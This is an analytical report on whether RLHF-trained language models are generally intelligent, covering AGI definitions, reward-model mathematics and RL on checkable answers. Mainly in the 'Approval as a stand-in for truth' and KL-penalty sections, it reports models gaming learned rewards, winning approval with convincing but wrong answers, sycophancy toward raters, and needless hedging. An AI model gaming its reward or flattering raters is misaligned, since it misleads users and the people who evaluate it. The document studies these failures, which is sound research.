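# Whether language models trained with human feedback are generally intelligent: common sense, self-directed reasoning and economic forecasts

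## The claim, the training of language models and the meanings of general intelligence

A large language model is a neural network that developers train on a very large body of text to predict what comes next. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini all run on such models. Since OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, researchers have disagreed about whether these systems are generally intelligent. Some think they already amount to artificial general intelligence (AGI), or soon will, which roughly means competence across the range of tasks that people can do or learn. Others think the models are fluent but not generally intelligent, because they lack common sense and cannot direct their own reasoning. Some forecasts of growth and employment depend on the answer, because they assume machines that can do most of what people do.

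In December 2026, the strongest models can work alone for days on tasks that cross several occupations and can write mathematical proofs that a computer verifies. Huxiu's *GPT-6已经这么强，为什么我们还不肯叫它AGI？* (2026) describes these abilities in GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September. These models remain unreliable on long tasks with vague goals. Astra scored 41.4% on AutomationBench, a test close to real office workflows, according to 吴's *AGI 怎样才算真的来了？* (2026).

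### The argument

The critics' case can be set out in numbered steps:

1. Training rewards a language model for producing likely text, and then for producing text that people approve of.
2. Training of this kind does not produce common sense or self-directed reasoning.
3. General intelligence needs both.
4. So language models that developers train in this way are not generally intelligent.
5. Their economic effect will therefore fall short of forecasts that assume they are.

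This is a reconstruction, but most of its parts were in print by 2023. In *Brain in a Vat*, Ma, Zhang and Zhu (2023) compared language models to the disembodied brains of Hilary Putnam's thought experiment, which speak fluently but have no contact with the things their words are about. They argued that a model that only compresses text does not know how to act in a new situation. To illustrate this, they had two sessions of GPT-4 talk to each other, starting from a remark about hot weather, and the sessions soon got stuck exchanging thanks. One conversation with a 2023 model is weak evidence about language models in general, but people still make the underlying argument. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, made a version of it at Davos in January 2026 (Kahn, 2026, *AI luminaries at Davos clash over how close human-level intelligence really is*). He argued that acting sensibly requires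 a world model, an internal representation good enough to predict what an action will lead to, and that language models cannot build one.

Goertzel (2023), in *Generative AI vs. AGI*, reached a similar conclusion by a different argument. He called the models of that year "closed-scope", meaning that they handle the kinds of tasks people have already written about on the internet. That scope is wider than any one person's, so the models look general, but Goertzel argued that they cannot apply what they have learned to contexts very unlike those in the training text.

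The steps are open to different kinds of objection. The description of training fitted ChatGPT in 2022 but leaves out much of what developers do now. The claim that such training cannot produce the two capacities is empirical, and it is hard to establish because knowing what a training objective rewards tells us little about the mechanisms a network develops to get that reward. Whether general intelligence needs common sense and self-direction is largely a question of definition. The economic conclusion needs the further assumption that the forecasts depend on general intelligence and would not hold for systems that are merely good at a great many jobs.

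### From tokens to agents

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given a sequence of tokens, it assigns each token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. To write, it picks a token according to those probabilities, adds it to the sequence and runs again.

Pretraining, the first and largest stage, adjusts the network's weights (the numbers inside it) to give a higher probability to the token that actually came next. The usual penalty is −log *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave to that token. With natural logarithms, the penalty is 0.69 when *p* is 0.5 and 4.6 when *p* is 0.01. Training repeats this adjustment over an enormous number of tokens.

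If the text "The glass bottle fell on the concrete and" continues with "shattered", a model that gave that word a high probability gets a lower training loss than one that did not. The objective therefore rewards some everyday knowledge, even though nobody wrote down a list of facts about bottles. But the report on the future of AI research by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI, 2025) points out that text omits the mundane knowledge that writers assume readers share. Its chapter on robots and other embodied systems argues that only interaction with the world can supply this knowledge. Both observations seem right as far as they go. The disagreement is over how much of the unwritten knowledge a network can infer from text.

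Pretraining produces a base model, which continues text and so may follow a question with another question, as on an exam sheet, instead of answering it. Developers therefore fine-tune the model by training it further on a smaller, more carefully chosen set of data, often starting with example answers written by people. They then use reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People choose between pairs of answers, a second network (the reward model) learns to predict their choices, and the developers adjust the language model towards answers that the reward model scores highly. These answers are the "approved text" in the argument. The next section gives the mathematics of this adjustment.

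Since 2024 the leading developers have added a large training stage of reinforcement learning on checkable answers, in which the reward comes from an automatic test, such as whether a sum is right or a program passes its tests. Developers use this to make reasoning models, which work through intermediate steps before they answer. The reward does not depend on whether people like those steps. A reasoning model has usually had human-feedback training as well, so "trained with human feedback" is still true of it but describes only part of its training.

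An agent is a model that runs in a loop. It acts, for instance by running a command or opening a web page, receives the result and acts again. The harness, the software around the model, supplies its observations, carries out its actions and determines what information it keeps between steps. It is often unclear how much of an agent's success or failure is due to the model and how much to the harness.

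### The two capacities

Common sense means having everyday knowledge of objects, people and situations and applying it without being told that it is relevant. A system can have the knowledge but fail to apply it. For example, it may answer correctly that milk goes off in the heat and still plan a delivery round that leaves the milk in a parked van all afternoon. A quiz about milk would not reveal this failure.

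In self-directed reasoning, a system chooses its own subgoals, seeks information, checks its work and decides when to stop. The phrase is not a standard technical term, and researchers study its parts under other names, mainly planning, self-correction, exploration and agency (or autonomy). LeCun, for example, talks about planning. *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026), by the AGI Society, an association of AGI researchers, describes a benchmark in which an agent must explore an unfamiliar environment and work out what the goal is.

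Ma and colleagues set a stricter standard, under which a generally intelligent agent generates new tasks for itself from a system of values. An agent that only pursued goals set by its user would not qualify, however well it planned. Some of the disagreement about whether models "direct themselves" arises because one side means steering towards a given goal and the other means having goals of their own.

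### What counts as general intelligence

The phrase "artificial general intelligence" is older than the current systems. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, traces an early definition to a 1997 discussion of international security. It covered systems usable in "essentially any phase of industrial or military operations" that would otherwise need human intelligence. Goertzel popularised the term by using it as the title of a 2005 collection of papers. He also noted that it has no agreed definition and compared it to "life", which biologists study without a sharp boundary. The lack of a boundary is harder to accept when people want to know whether a particular machine qualifies.

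François Chollet, then at Google, proposed the definition that gives the least credit to trained skill. *On the Measure of Intelligence* (Chollet, 2019) defines intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires skills over some range of tasks, taking into account its built-in knowledge (priors), its experience and how far the tasks depart from that experience. His reason is that an engineer with unlimited data or unlimited built-in knowledge can produce any level of skill at chess in a system that can't learn anything else. We credit a human chess champion with intelligence because we know that nobody is born playing chess and that the champion had to learn it with abilities that serve for other things, but we can't make the same inference about a machine that acquired its skill differently.

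Chollet's formal version separates an "intelligent system" from the "skill program" it produces. During training, the system generates a program, the program responds to a situation, the task returns a score and some feedback, and the system revises itself. The evaluation then presents new situations to the finished program. If two systems have the same priors and the same amount of practice, the one that ends up with more skill is more intelligent. In this scheme, a neural network whose training has ended is a skill program, and any intelligence lies in the procedure that trained it. Language models fit the scheme awkwardly because they can pick up a new task from a few examples in the prompt, with no change to their weights, so there is a case for treating the frozen network as a learner in its own right. Chollet also treats generality as a matter of degree, relative to a range of tasks.

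OpenAI defines AGI in its charter as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Under this definition, it doesn't matter how a system acquired its abilities or how much data it used. Goertzel recounts that the AI researcher Nils Nilsson had earlier held that human-level AI would mean automating most of the tasks people do for pay. Nilsson wanted to achieve this with systems that people could teach any job, so learning matters in his account as the means.

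For some years, a contract between Microsoft and OpenAI also depended on the term. According to *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (Willison, 2026), Microsoft would have lost its commercial rights to OpenAI's technology once AGI arrived, but this clause appeared to end in April 2026.

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines AGI by human cognitive abilities rather than by learning efficiency or work. A system qualifies if it can "match or exceed the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult". The paper takes its account of these abilities from Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a psychological theory based on a century of statistical analysis of cognitive tests, and divides general intelligence into ten areas worth ten points each.

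| Area | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| Total out of 100 | 27 | 57 |

These figures fit poorly with the critics' argument, because GPT-4 already had both of the points given for common sense, out of a hundred overall, and GPT-5 had the one given for planning. GPT-5 scored zero on storing new memories and on adaptation, which here means working out an unstated sorting rule from feedback. Adaptation is part of the self-direction this report is about, so the critics can cite that score. They can also object that the common-sense test's sample questions ask directly for the knowledge,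 such as what happens to a dropped bottle, and so don't check whether a model uses it unprompted. Gary Marcus, a long-standing critic of language models, is one of the paper's many co-authors.

*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), a paper on how to judge claims about AGI, credits the psychological approach with fixing its list of abilities in advance, so that nobody can shrink the list to what a given system does well. It also notes that the approach does not require transfer to novel conditions, which is what Chollet cares about. Hendrycks and colleagues say that their score does not measure economic value or predict automation, and they point out that the iPhone earns billions without being generally intelligent.

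So a system can meet one definition and not the other. One that needed a thousand lifetimes of practice for each occupation, but then did most of them better than people, would meet OpenAI's definition and score poorly on Chollet's. Results also differ in practice. Astra got 99.9% on the latest of the puzzle tests descended from Chollet's work (62.7% with the standard harness), but 吴 reports that it got only 59.3% on Agents' Last Exam, a test of complex professional tasks, which is far from outperforming people at most paid work. The organisation behind the puzzles does not claim that Astra is AGI.

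Four scholars at the University of California San Diego have argued in *Nature* that language models are already generally intelligent. As Johnson explains in the university's account of their essay, they require breadth across domains and real competence within them, at the level of an individual human being. Since no person knows everything or avoids all mistakes, they don't require a machine to do so. They also hold that greater autonomy does not make a system more intelligent, which rejects half of what the critics say general intelligence needs. Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind, sets a standard that almost no individual could meet. Kahn quotes him as requiring all human cognitive capabilities, "and I mean all", up to the creativity of the greatest scientists and artists. By that standard, he called the systems of January 2026 "nowhere near" AGI. Because their definitions differ,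 the San Diego scholars and Hassabis could agree on every test result and still disagree about whether a system is generally intelligent.

OpenAI, which includes autonomy in its definition, and Ma and colleagues treat self-direction as necessary for general intelligence, but the San Diego scholars do not. Declaring that AGI has arrived without defining it therefore settles very little. After Astra's release, Jensen Huang, who runs the chip company Nvidia, and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, both declared that it had arrived, and the AGI Society noted that neither had named a definition or a test. According to Huxiu, Brockman told reporters that AGI had become more of a concept for OpenAI's mission.

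Forecasts also change with the wording of the question. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) reports that researchers' median dates differed by more than 69 years depending on whether the question described the full automation of labour or machines able to do most human professions as well as a typical person.

### The 2025 survey of AI researchers

Critics often cite a survey in AAAI's March 2025 report, in which 76% of respondents thought "scaling up current AI approaches" to yield AGI was "unlikely" or "very unlikely" to succeed. Fortune (2025) presented the result as support for LeCun against the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic, who were then saying AGI was close.

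The survey had 475 respondents, of whom 67% gave academia as their main affiliation and 19% gave corporate research. Respondents chose which topics to answer questions about. A little over 55% answered the questions on reasoning and 31% answered those on embodied AI, so the 76% is probably a share of the people who chose the AGI topic, not of all 475.

The question's wording matters more than the sample. It covered all current approaches, not just language models, and asked whether scaling them up would be enough. According to The Decoder's summary, the accompanying report found today's systems weak at long-term planning, continual learning, memory for particular events and causal reasoning. But a respondent could expect researchers to fix all these weaknesses within a few years and still answer "very unlikely". Hassabis held a similar view in January 2026, when he thought one or two more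 breakthroughs might be necessary and put the chance of AGI within the decade at 50%.

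## How training on human feedback works and what it can add to a model

The second step of the critics' argument is that rewarding a model for likely text, and then for text that people approve of, will not give it common sense or self-directed reasoning. Critics often support this by claiming that the approval stage adds no abilities and only makes the model more likely to do some of the things it could already do. The mathematics of the procedure partly supports this claim, but less than it first seems to.

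### Learning a reward from comparisons

The method comes from work on video games and simulated robots. In reinforcement learning, a program tries actions and shifts towards those that earn more reward, so someone has to specify the reward. The score can serve as the reward in a video game, but it is hard to write a formula for a good backflip. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, instead showed people pairs of clips of the program's behaviour, each one or two seconds long, and asked which was better. A reward model learned to predict these choices, and the program trained on its predictions as if they were a score. After 900 comparisons, which took less than an hour, a simulated hopping robot could do repeated backflips and land upright.

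The learned reward could also go wrong. When the researchers collected all the comparisons at the start of training, a program playing Pong sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score any, which led to very long rallies.

OpenAI later used the method on text. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, turned the base model GPT-3 into InstructGPT, which follows instructions. Contractors first wrote good answers (demonstrations) to about 13,000 prompts, and the researchers trained GPT-3 on these with the same −log *p* penalty as in pretraining. The contractors then ranked between four and nine of the model's answers to each of about 33,000 prompts. A ranking of nine answers contains 36 pairwise comparisons.

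The reward model takes a prompt and an answer and outputs a single number, *r*. The researchers fitted it with the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 that turns pairwise choices into scores, much as chess ratings do:

P(A preferred to B) = exp(r(A)) / [exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B))]

The probability depends only on the difference between the two scores. A difference of 0 gives 50%, a difference of 1 gives 73% and a difference of 3 gives 95%. The loss for each comparison is the negative natural log of the probability that the reward model assigned to the contractor's actual choice. If the contractor chose A, the loss is 0.31 when the reward model scored A higher by 1, and 1.31 when it scored A lower by 1.

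Only the differences between scores matter, so a score of zero has no special meaning. A high score means that people would probably choose that answer over the others, but all the answers may be wrong. People also disagree about which answer is better. The contractors agreed about 73% of the time, and reward models correctly predicted 69.6% of the choices made by contractors whose choices were not in their training data.

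### Reward minus a penalty for drifting

In the last stage, a reinforcement-learning algorithm trains the language model to give answers that the reward model scores highly. The reward model is reliable only on text similar to what people compared. Casper, Davies and colleagues (2023) note in *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that, without any restraint, language models often learn to write nonsense that happens to score well. Developers therefore subtract a penalty from the score for drifting from the starting model.

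Write p(y) for the starting model's probability of giving answer y to some prompt, and q(y) for the new model's. The quantity to maximise is

Σ q(y) r(y) − β Σ q(y) log[q(y)/p(y)]

The first sum is the average reward. The second is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far q has moved from p, and β sets how heavily that movement is penalized.

The best q has an exact formula, which Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) use in *Direct Preference Optimization*. The probabilities must add up to one, so we add a Lagrange multiplier λ for that constraint and set the derivative with respect to each q(y) to zero:

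r(y) − β log[q(y)/p(y)] − β − λ = 0

Solving for the logarithm gives log[q(y)/p(y)] = r(y)/β + a constant that is the same for every answer. Taking exponentials,

q(y) = p(y) exp(r(y)/β) / Z

where Z is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to one. This is the maximum and not a minimum, because the quantity is concave in q. In words, the new probability is proportional to the old probability times exp(reward/β).

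Suppose a model has three possible answers to a prompt:

| Answer | Old probability | Reward | New probability, β = 1 | New probability, β = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common | 0.90 | 0 | 0.67 | 0.16 |
| Less common | 0.09 | 1 | 0.18 | 0.12 |
| Rare | 0.01 | 3 | 0.15 | 0.72 |

At β = 1, the three products are 0.90, 0.09 × e ≈ 0.245 and 0.01 × e³ ≈ 0.201. Dividing each by their sum, about 1.35, gives the new probabilities. Halving β squares each exponential factor, which makes the rare answer the most likely one.

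The rare answer becomes more likely than the common one when its advantage in reward, divided by β, exceeds the logarithm of the ratio of the common answer's old probability to the rare one's. Here the advantage is 3 and the ratio is 90, which has a logarithm of about 4.5, so this happens when β falls below 3/4.5, or about 0.67. Li and Liu (2026), in *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training*, point out that behaviour can therefore change suddenly even though training has only reweighted answers the model could already give. An answer with an old probability of exactly zero stays at zero, whatever its reward.

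Rafailov and colleagues also rearranged the formula to express the reward in terms of the best model, as β log[q(y)/p(y)] plus a term that cancels when we compare two answers to the same prompt. Developers can therefore put this expression into the Bradley-Terry loss and train the language model directly on the comparisons, without a separate reward model. In tests on models of up to 6 billion parameters, this method did at least as well as the older procedure. Both aim at the same optimum, but in the newer method the model does not write new answers during training, so it has less chance of discovering anything.

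### What InstructGPT gained and lost

Contractors preferred the largest InstructGPT's answers to the original GPT-3's 85% of the time, and 71% of the time when GPT-3's prompt included examples of following instructions. They even preferred the answers of an InstructGPT with 1.3 billion parameters to those of a GPT-3 with 175 billion. A separate group of contractors, who had supplied none of the training data, had similar preferences.

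Results on standard benchmarks were worse. The scores below are for the 175-billion-parameter models with examples in the prompt, and higher is better.

| Test | GPT-3 | Demonstrations only | Human feedback | Human feedback plus pretraining text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag (plausible continuations of everyday scenes) | 79.1 | 74.1 | 75.9 | 82.0 |
| SQuADv2 (questions about a passage) | 69.8 | 65.9 | 52.0 | 69.9 |
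| DROP (questions that need counting or arithmetic) | 35.3 | 35.9 | 27.8 | 33.3 |
| French to English translation | 39.9 | 35.1 | 26.6 | 36.8 |

The last column shows the results when the researchers also kept training the model on ordinary pretraining text during reinforcement learning, which recovered most of the losses. It recovered less when the prompt contained no examples. The DROP score fell from 27.5 to 13.1 and came back only to 15.2. Making the drift penalty a hundred times stronger did not fix the losses in a smaller model.

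Of these tests, HellaSwag comes closest to measuring common sense, and training on human feedback alone lowered the model's score on it by about three points. People liked the model's answers much more after this training, but the model showed no gain in everyday knowledge on this test.

### The claim that feedback only selects

The formula is good evidence for the critics, since it multiplies old probabilities, and an output that had zero probability before training still has zero afterward. *LIMA* (2023) stated this idea as the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis, which holds that a model acquires its knowledge and capabilities "almost entirely during pretraining" and that later training teaches it which formats to use with people. If that is right, a small set of examples should be enough for the later training, and *LIMA* used only 1,000. *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis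 via Task Complexity* (2026) lists other evidence for the hypothesis, including work that adapted pretrained models to complex tasks by changing a few of their parameters, or with just a well-designed prompt.

InstructGPT's reinforcement learning took less than 2% of the computation used to pretrain GPT-3. The contractors' rankings contained under 100 kilobytes of information, even if we assume nine answers for every prompt, which is far too little to teach a model much about the world.

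Even a small amount of feedback can be enough to teach a skill. The 900 comparisons used to teach the backflip contain at most about 225 bytes of information, and the network that learned from them started with random weights. It learned mostly by practicing in the simulator, and the comparisons only guided that practice.

The claim that feedback only selects becomes empty if any behavior with a minute chance of occurring counts as already present. By that standard, even the random network could already do a backflip. Li and Liu note that a language model gives practically every sequence of tokens a probability above zero, so in this strict sense no output is ever missing. A program that typed at random would also have some chance of writing any given proof, but that wouldn't mean it could do mathematics.

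Li and Liu propose judging training by what a model can produce within a realistic number of attempts. Training elicits an ability if it makes the model more reliable at something it could already do within that number, and creates one if it lets the model do something it previously could not. By this standard, many impressive gains are elicitation. *Primitives and Paths* (2026) reports that base models often catch up with versions trained by reinforcement learning when both get many attempts at each problem. That evidence comes from reasoning tasks, where automatic checks, not people, usually provide the reward.

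Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models*, tested the critics' claim by controlling how likely a behaviour was before training. They also used automatic rewards rather than human feedback, but reward changes probabilities in the same way. The claim held well in one experiment, where a model earned a reward only if it produced a particular film quote. A model that produced the quote 3.5% of the time before training reached 99.9%. Another rose from 0.5% to 10%, and a third, which never produced the quote in 10,000 samples, stayed at zero.

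On one competition mathematics problem, a model was right 3.9% of the time. Training that rewarded only correct final answers raised this to 10%, while training that gave partial credit for progress through the steps of the solution raised it to 92%. Some of the new solutions also combined steps differently from the reference solution. The experiment covered a single problem, and the judge had the correct steps to check against, so it shows that training can make rare behaviour common, but not that the skill carries over to other problems. When the researchers first trained a version of the model to avoid the right answer, partial credit increased its score for steps, but it never reached the end of the solution.

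Partial credit can greatly reduce the number of attempts a model needs to learn a long solution. Suppose a solution takes ten steps and the model has a one in ten chance of getting each step right. It will produce a complete solution about once in ten billion attempts. If it gets credit for each correct step, it can learn the first step from a few dozen attempts and then go on to the second, and it may learn the whole solution in only hundreds of attempts.

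Human feedback often works like partial credit, because people can prefer a bad attempt to a worse one. In the driving game Enduro, a program that explores at random rarely overtakes another car. Christiano and colleagues found that people rewarded any progress towards overtaking, and the program that learned from their choices beat one that used the same algorithm but learned from the game's own score.

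The formula describes an optimum, but limited sampling may keep real training from getting near it. InstructGPT's reinforcement learning sampled about eight answers per prompt (256,000 answers to about 31,000 prompts). An answer with a 1% chance of being sampled, like the rare one in the table, would therefore have a 92% chance of never appearing for its prompt. The drift penalty probably limited training much less. With InstructGPT's β of 0.02, the optimum multiplies the odds of an answer that people prefer 73% of the time by e⁵⁰, or about 5 × 10²¹.

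Theoretical work confirms that training can fail even to select good answers reliably. *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training* (2026) proves that under a simple reinforcement-learning algorithm, a model's coverage (roughly, how much probability it gives to good answers) can become exponentially worse than the base model's, with or without a drift penalty. *Post-Training with Policy Gradients* (2026) shows that when only the final result earns a reward, any method may need exponentially many reward queries to improve much on the base model. Both results describe worst cases, and ordinary tasks may be much easier.

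Developers can avoid some of this by training in rounds, starting each round from the latest model. In the formula, two rounds at β = 1 have the same effect as one round at β = 0.5, so the rare answer goes from 0.01 to 0.15 and then to 0.72. In practice, repetition can do more than a weaker penalty, because each round samples from a better model, and answers that were too rare to appear in the first round may appear in the third. *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training* describes training that stalled with a fixed reference model, and tests a method that resets the reference every 100 steps.

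The claim also fails when fine-tuning demonstrations contain facts or methods that the pretraining text lacked. In *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis*, Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx (2024) found that performance in mathematics, coding and other areas kept improving as they added fine-tuning examples, and that suitable training made models much better at using new knowledge in multi-step questions. They call the hypothesis an over-simplification at best. *Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment* (2025) reached a more moderate result. Adding only the superficial part of the later training to a base model reproduced much of the effect, especially on safety and toxic language, but not all of it.

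Finally, the formula treats each prompt separately, whereas a network uses the same weights for all of them. InstructGPT's fine-tuning data was more than 96% English, yet the model could follow some instructions in French and answer questions about code. GPT-3 could also do these things with careful prompting, so the training elicited abilities the model already had. But eliciting an ability is harder to distinguish from creating one on long tasks, where greater reliability at each step can produce what a user would call a new ability. A model that gets each step right 90% of the time will complete a 50-step task about once in 200 attempts, while one that gets each step right 99% of the time will succeed about 60% of the time.

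I therefore think the claim is roughly right for style, factual recall, and behaviour too rare to appear in training, but wrong as a general rule.

Even where feedback only selects among abilities a model already has, this does not establish the critics' further claim that the model lacks common sense and self-direction. Those capacities would have to come from pretraining or some other stage, and the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis credits pretraining with nearly everything a model can do. A critic who relies on that hypothesis still has to show that pretraining does not produce them.

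### Approval as a stand-in for truth

A different criticism is that human feedback trains a model towards the wrong target. Andrej Karpathy, a former OpenAI researcher, explained this with the game of Go, as reported in The Decoder's *AI researcher says that ChatGPT's "secret ingredient" may be holding back LLM*. DeepMind's AlphaGo became stronger than the best human players by playing against itself and optimising for wins. If DeepMind had used human feedback, people would have compared board positions, and a reward model would have learned from perhaps 100,000 comparisons which positions look good. AlphaGo would then have optimised for positions that look good to people, even when those positions lose. Karpathy argued that language models are in this situation, since their reward measures what raters seem to like and not whether a problem has been solved.

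Suppose the rare answer in the worked example is wrong but earns its reward of 3 by being very convincing. Training at β = 0.5 would still raise its probability from 1% to 72%, because an answer's truth affects the result only through its effect on people's choices.

Casper and colleagues separate problems that better practice could fix from those that come with the method. They put two problems with human judges in the second group. The first is that people judge difficult work badly. Casper and colleagues cite a study in which people checking a model's summaries missed over half of the critical errors, even with unlimited time. The second is that people can be misled, because models trained on human feedback can sound confident when they are wrong, and people rate confident answers more highly.

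A related problem is sycophancy, where a model wins approval by agreeing with what the rater already believes. Casper and colleagues report that human feedback can make this worse in some cases. But base models do it too, and in 2023 it was unclear how much of it feedback caused.

Comparisons also lose information about how much better one answer is than another. Casper and colleagues give the example of a rater choosing between option A, which is always worth 1 to the rater, and option B, which is worth 10 but whose value the rater overlooks 60% of the time. The rater will choose A in most comparisons, even though B is better on average.

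Training on human feedback can make a model appear to lack common sense. When Ouyang and colleagues asked InstructGPT what happens if you fire a cannonball at a pumpkin at high speed, its answer was that there was no way to predict this accurately, followed by a list of the factors involved. They suspect the model hedges like this partly because they had told contractors to reward humility. GPT-3, which had no such training, answered that the pumpkin was a strong magnet and would pull the cannonball in. A silly answer from a fine-tuned model may therefore reflect what raters rewarded rather than a gap in the model's knowledge.

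Human feedback can also lower accuracy. The New Atlantis' *The Era of Predictive AI Is Almost Over* reports that the base version of GPT-4 scored 90% on a microeconomics exam, while the version trained with human feedback scored 77%. But the two did about equally well across a wide set of tests. Casper and colleagues add that the feedback stage harmed GPT-4's calibration, or how well its confidence matched its accuracy.

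When people can check an answer, their approval is often a good guide to whether it is true. InstructGPT gave truthful and informative answers about twice as often as GPT-3 on TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions. On tasks such as summarising a given text, it made up information 21% of the time, compared with 41% for GPT-3. Approval is a much worse guide when the work is too hard for the rater to judge. This matters more now than it did in 2022, because models write long proofs and programs.

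Developers have responded partly by changing who or what judges the answers. In Anthropic's Constitutional AI, the model criticises and revises its own answers according to a written list of principles, and trains on the revisions. Another model, instead of a person, then chooses between answers. This is much cheaper than hiring people, but an AI judge can also consistently overlook some flaws.

OpenAI has also had people grade each step of a mathematical solution. The New Atlantis reports that this produced a better model than rewarding correct final answers, which fits the results on partial credit. For mathematics and code, developers now rely heavily on automatic checks, which are closer to the win-or-loss signal used to train AlphaGo. Karpathy's objection is harder to answer for other work, because nobody has an objective test of whether a joke is funny or a summary is good.

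## Reinforcement learning on checkable answers and how far the resulting reasoning generalises

The critics' argument starts from two kinds of reward, one for likely text and one for text that people approve of. Developers now also train leading models on checkable answers, a method called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). A wrong final answer gets no reward, however convincing a human rater would find the solution. OpenAI's o1, in 2024, was among the first models trained this way on a large scale. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes how the Chinese developer DeepSeek then applied the method to a base model without fine-tuning it first. Nobody had rated that model's answers, so an argument about human approval does not apply to it.

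A critic can repair the argument by adding the new reward to its first step. In the second step, the critic must then claim that even rewarding correct answers does not produce self-directed reasoning, or produces it only for the kinds of problem the model practised on. Researchers have tested parts of this claim.

### One training step

Suppose a model is training on a competition problem whose answer is 73. It samples eight solutions, and a program gives each one a reward of 1 if its final answer is 73 and 0 otherwise. If two are right, the average reward is 0.25. For a coding problem, the program runs tests instead of checking a final answer.

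A widely used algorithm called GRPO (group relative policy optimization) then turns each reward into a score:

score = (reward − group average) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

The standard deviation here is 0.433, so each correct solution scores 0.75/0.433 = 1.73 and each wrong one scores −0.58. The algorithm adjusts the weights to make every token in the correct solutions more likely and every token in the wrong ones less likely, in proportion to the scores. A cap removes any gain from moving a token's probability too far in one update. The model then writes new solutions to other problems, and the cycle repeats.

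| Correct solutions out of 8 | Score of each correct solution | Score of each wrong solution |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 0 |
| 1 | 2.65 | −0.38 |
| 2 | 1.73 | −0.58 |
| 4 | 1.00 | −1.00 |
| 7 | 0.38 | −2.65 |
| 8 | 0 | – |

Training reinforces a correct solution most strongly when few of the other attempts at the same problem succeed. If all eight solutions succeed or all eight fail, none beats the average, and the model learns nothing from that problem.

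The score applies to the whole solution, so if a correct solution contains a false step that didn't affect the answer, the update makes that step more likely too. Training doesn't show the model better solutions than its own, so it can learn only from solutions it generates.

### The many-attempts test

That last fact is the basis of a dispute over whether this training creates abilities or only makes existing ones reliable. The dispute turns on a simple piece of arithmetic. A model that solves a problem on 5% of its attempts fails on 95% of them. If the attempts are independent, it fails on all of 64 attempts with probability 0.95⁶⁴, or about 4%, so it has about a 96% chance of solving the problem at least once. In general the chance is

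1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

where p is the chance of success on one attempt and k is the number of attempts. Researchers call the average of this over a set of problems pass@k. If training raised p from 5% to 90%, the model would look eighteen times better on single attempts and barely better over 64.

Yue and colleagues reasoned that if training creates abilities, a trained model should solve more problems than its base model even when both get many attempts. They mostly found that the base model solved more. The table gives their results, in per cent, for Qwen2.5-7B, an open model with 7 billion parameters, before and after 450 steps of GRPO. Omni-MATH consists of olympiad-level problems, 2,000 of which were used for training.

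| Problems | Base, 1 attempt | Trained, 1 attempt | Base, 256 attempts | Trained, 256 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Omni-MATH, used in training | 9.9 | 42.5 | 67.2 | 64.3 |
| Omni-MATH, held back | 10.2 | 28.3 | 69.1 | 63.9 |
| MATH500 | 34.5 | 76.3 | 96.2 | 95.4 |

On AIME24, 30 problems from an American school competition, a base model solved 23 at least once and its trained version solved 19, all of which the base model had also solved. On about 50 coding problems, the base model solved 23 and the trained model solved 20, including only one that the base model had missed.

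The two scores can move in opposite directions. If a base model has a 5% chance of solving each of two problems in one attempt, training might raise that chance to 90% on one problem and lower it to zero on the other. The average chance of solving a problem in one attempt would then rise from 5% to 45%, while the average chance of solving it at least once in 64 attempts would fall from 96% to 50%.

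A base model with 256 tries at a numerical answer could have guessed it, so Yue and colleagues read the successful solutions to the hardest AIME24 problems. They found at least one valid line of reasoning for five of the six base-model successes they could judge, and for four of the trained model's six. The coding results followed the same pattern, and guessing is very unlikely to produce a program that passes its tests.

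These results are good evidence that this training mostly made models more reliable. They are also hard to reconcile with the critics' view that predicting text produces no reasoning. If a base model can write valid solutions to two-thirds of a set of olympiad problems within 256 attempts, then even allowing for some lucky guesses, it already had much of the relevant ability before anyone rewarded it for a correct answer.

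The study covered models of up to 32 billion parameters and fairly short training runs, and Yue and colleagues left open whether much more training would change the result. They did find one method, distillation, that clearly widened the range of problems a small model could solve. In distillation, the model trains on solutions written by a stronger one.

### Replies from longer and more careful training

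*Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (Chen, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) argues that the score over many attempts would fall even if training did add abilities. Suppose a model solves a practice problem in one of eight attempts. If its true chance is about one in eight, it is already practically certain to succeed within 256 attempts, so more practice on that problem cannot raise the score. But the practice makes the model favour its usual solutions more strongly, and it may lose rarer approaches that other problems need.

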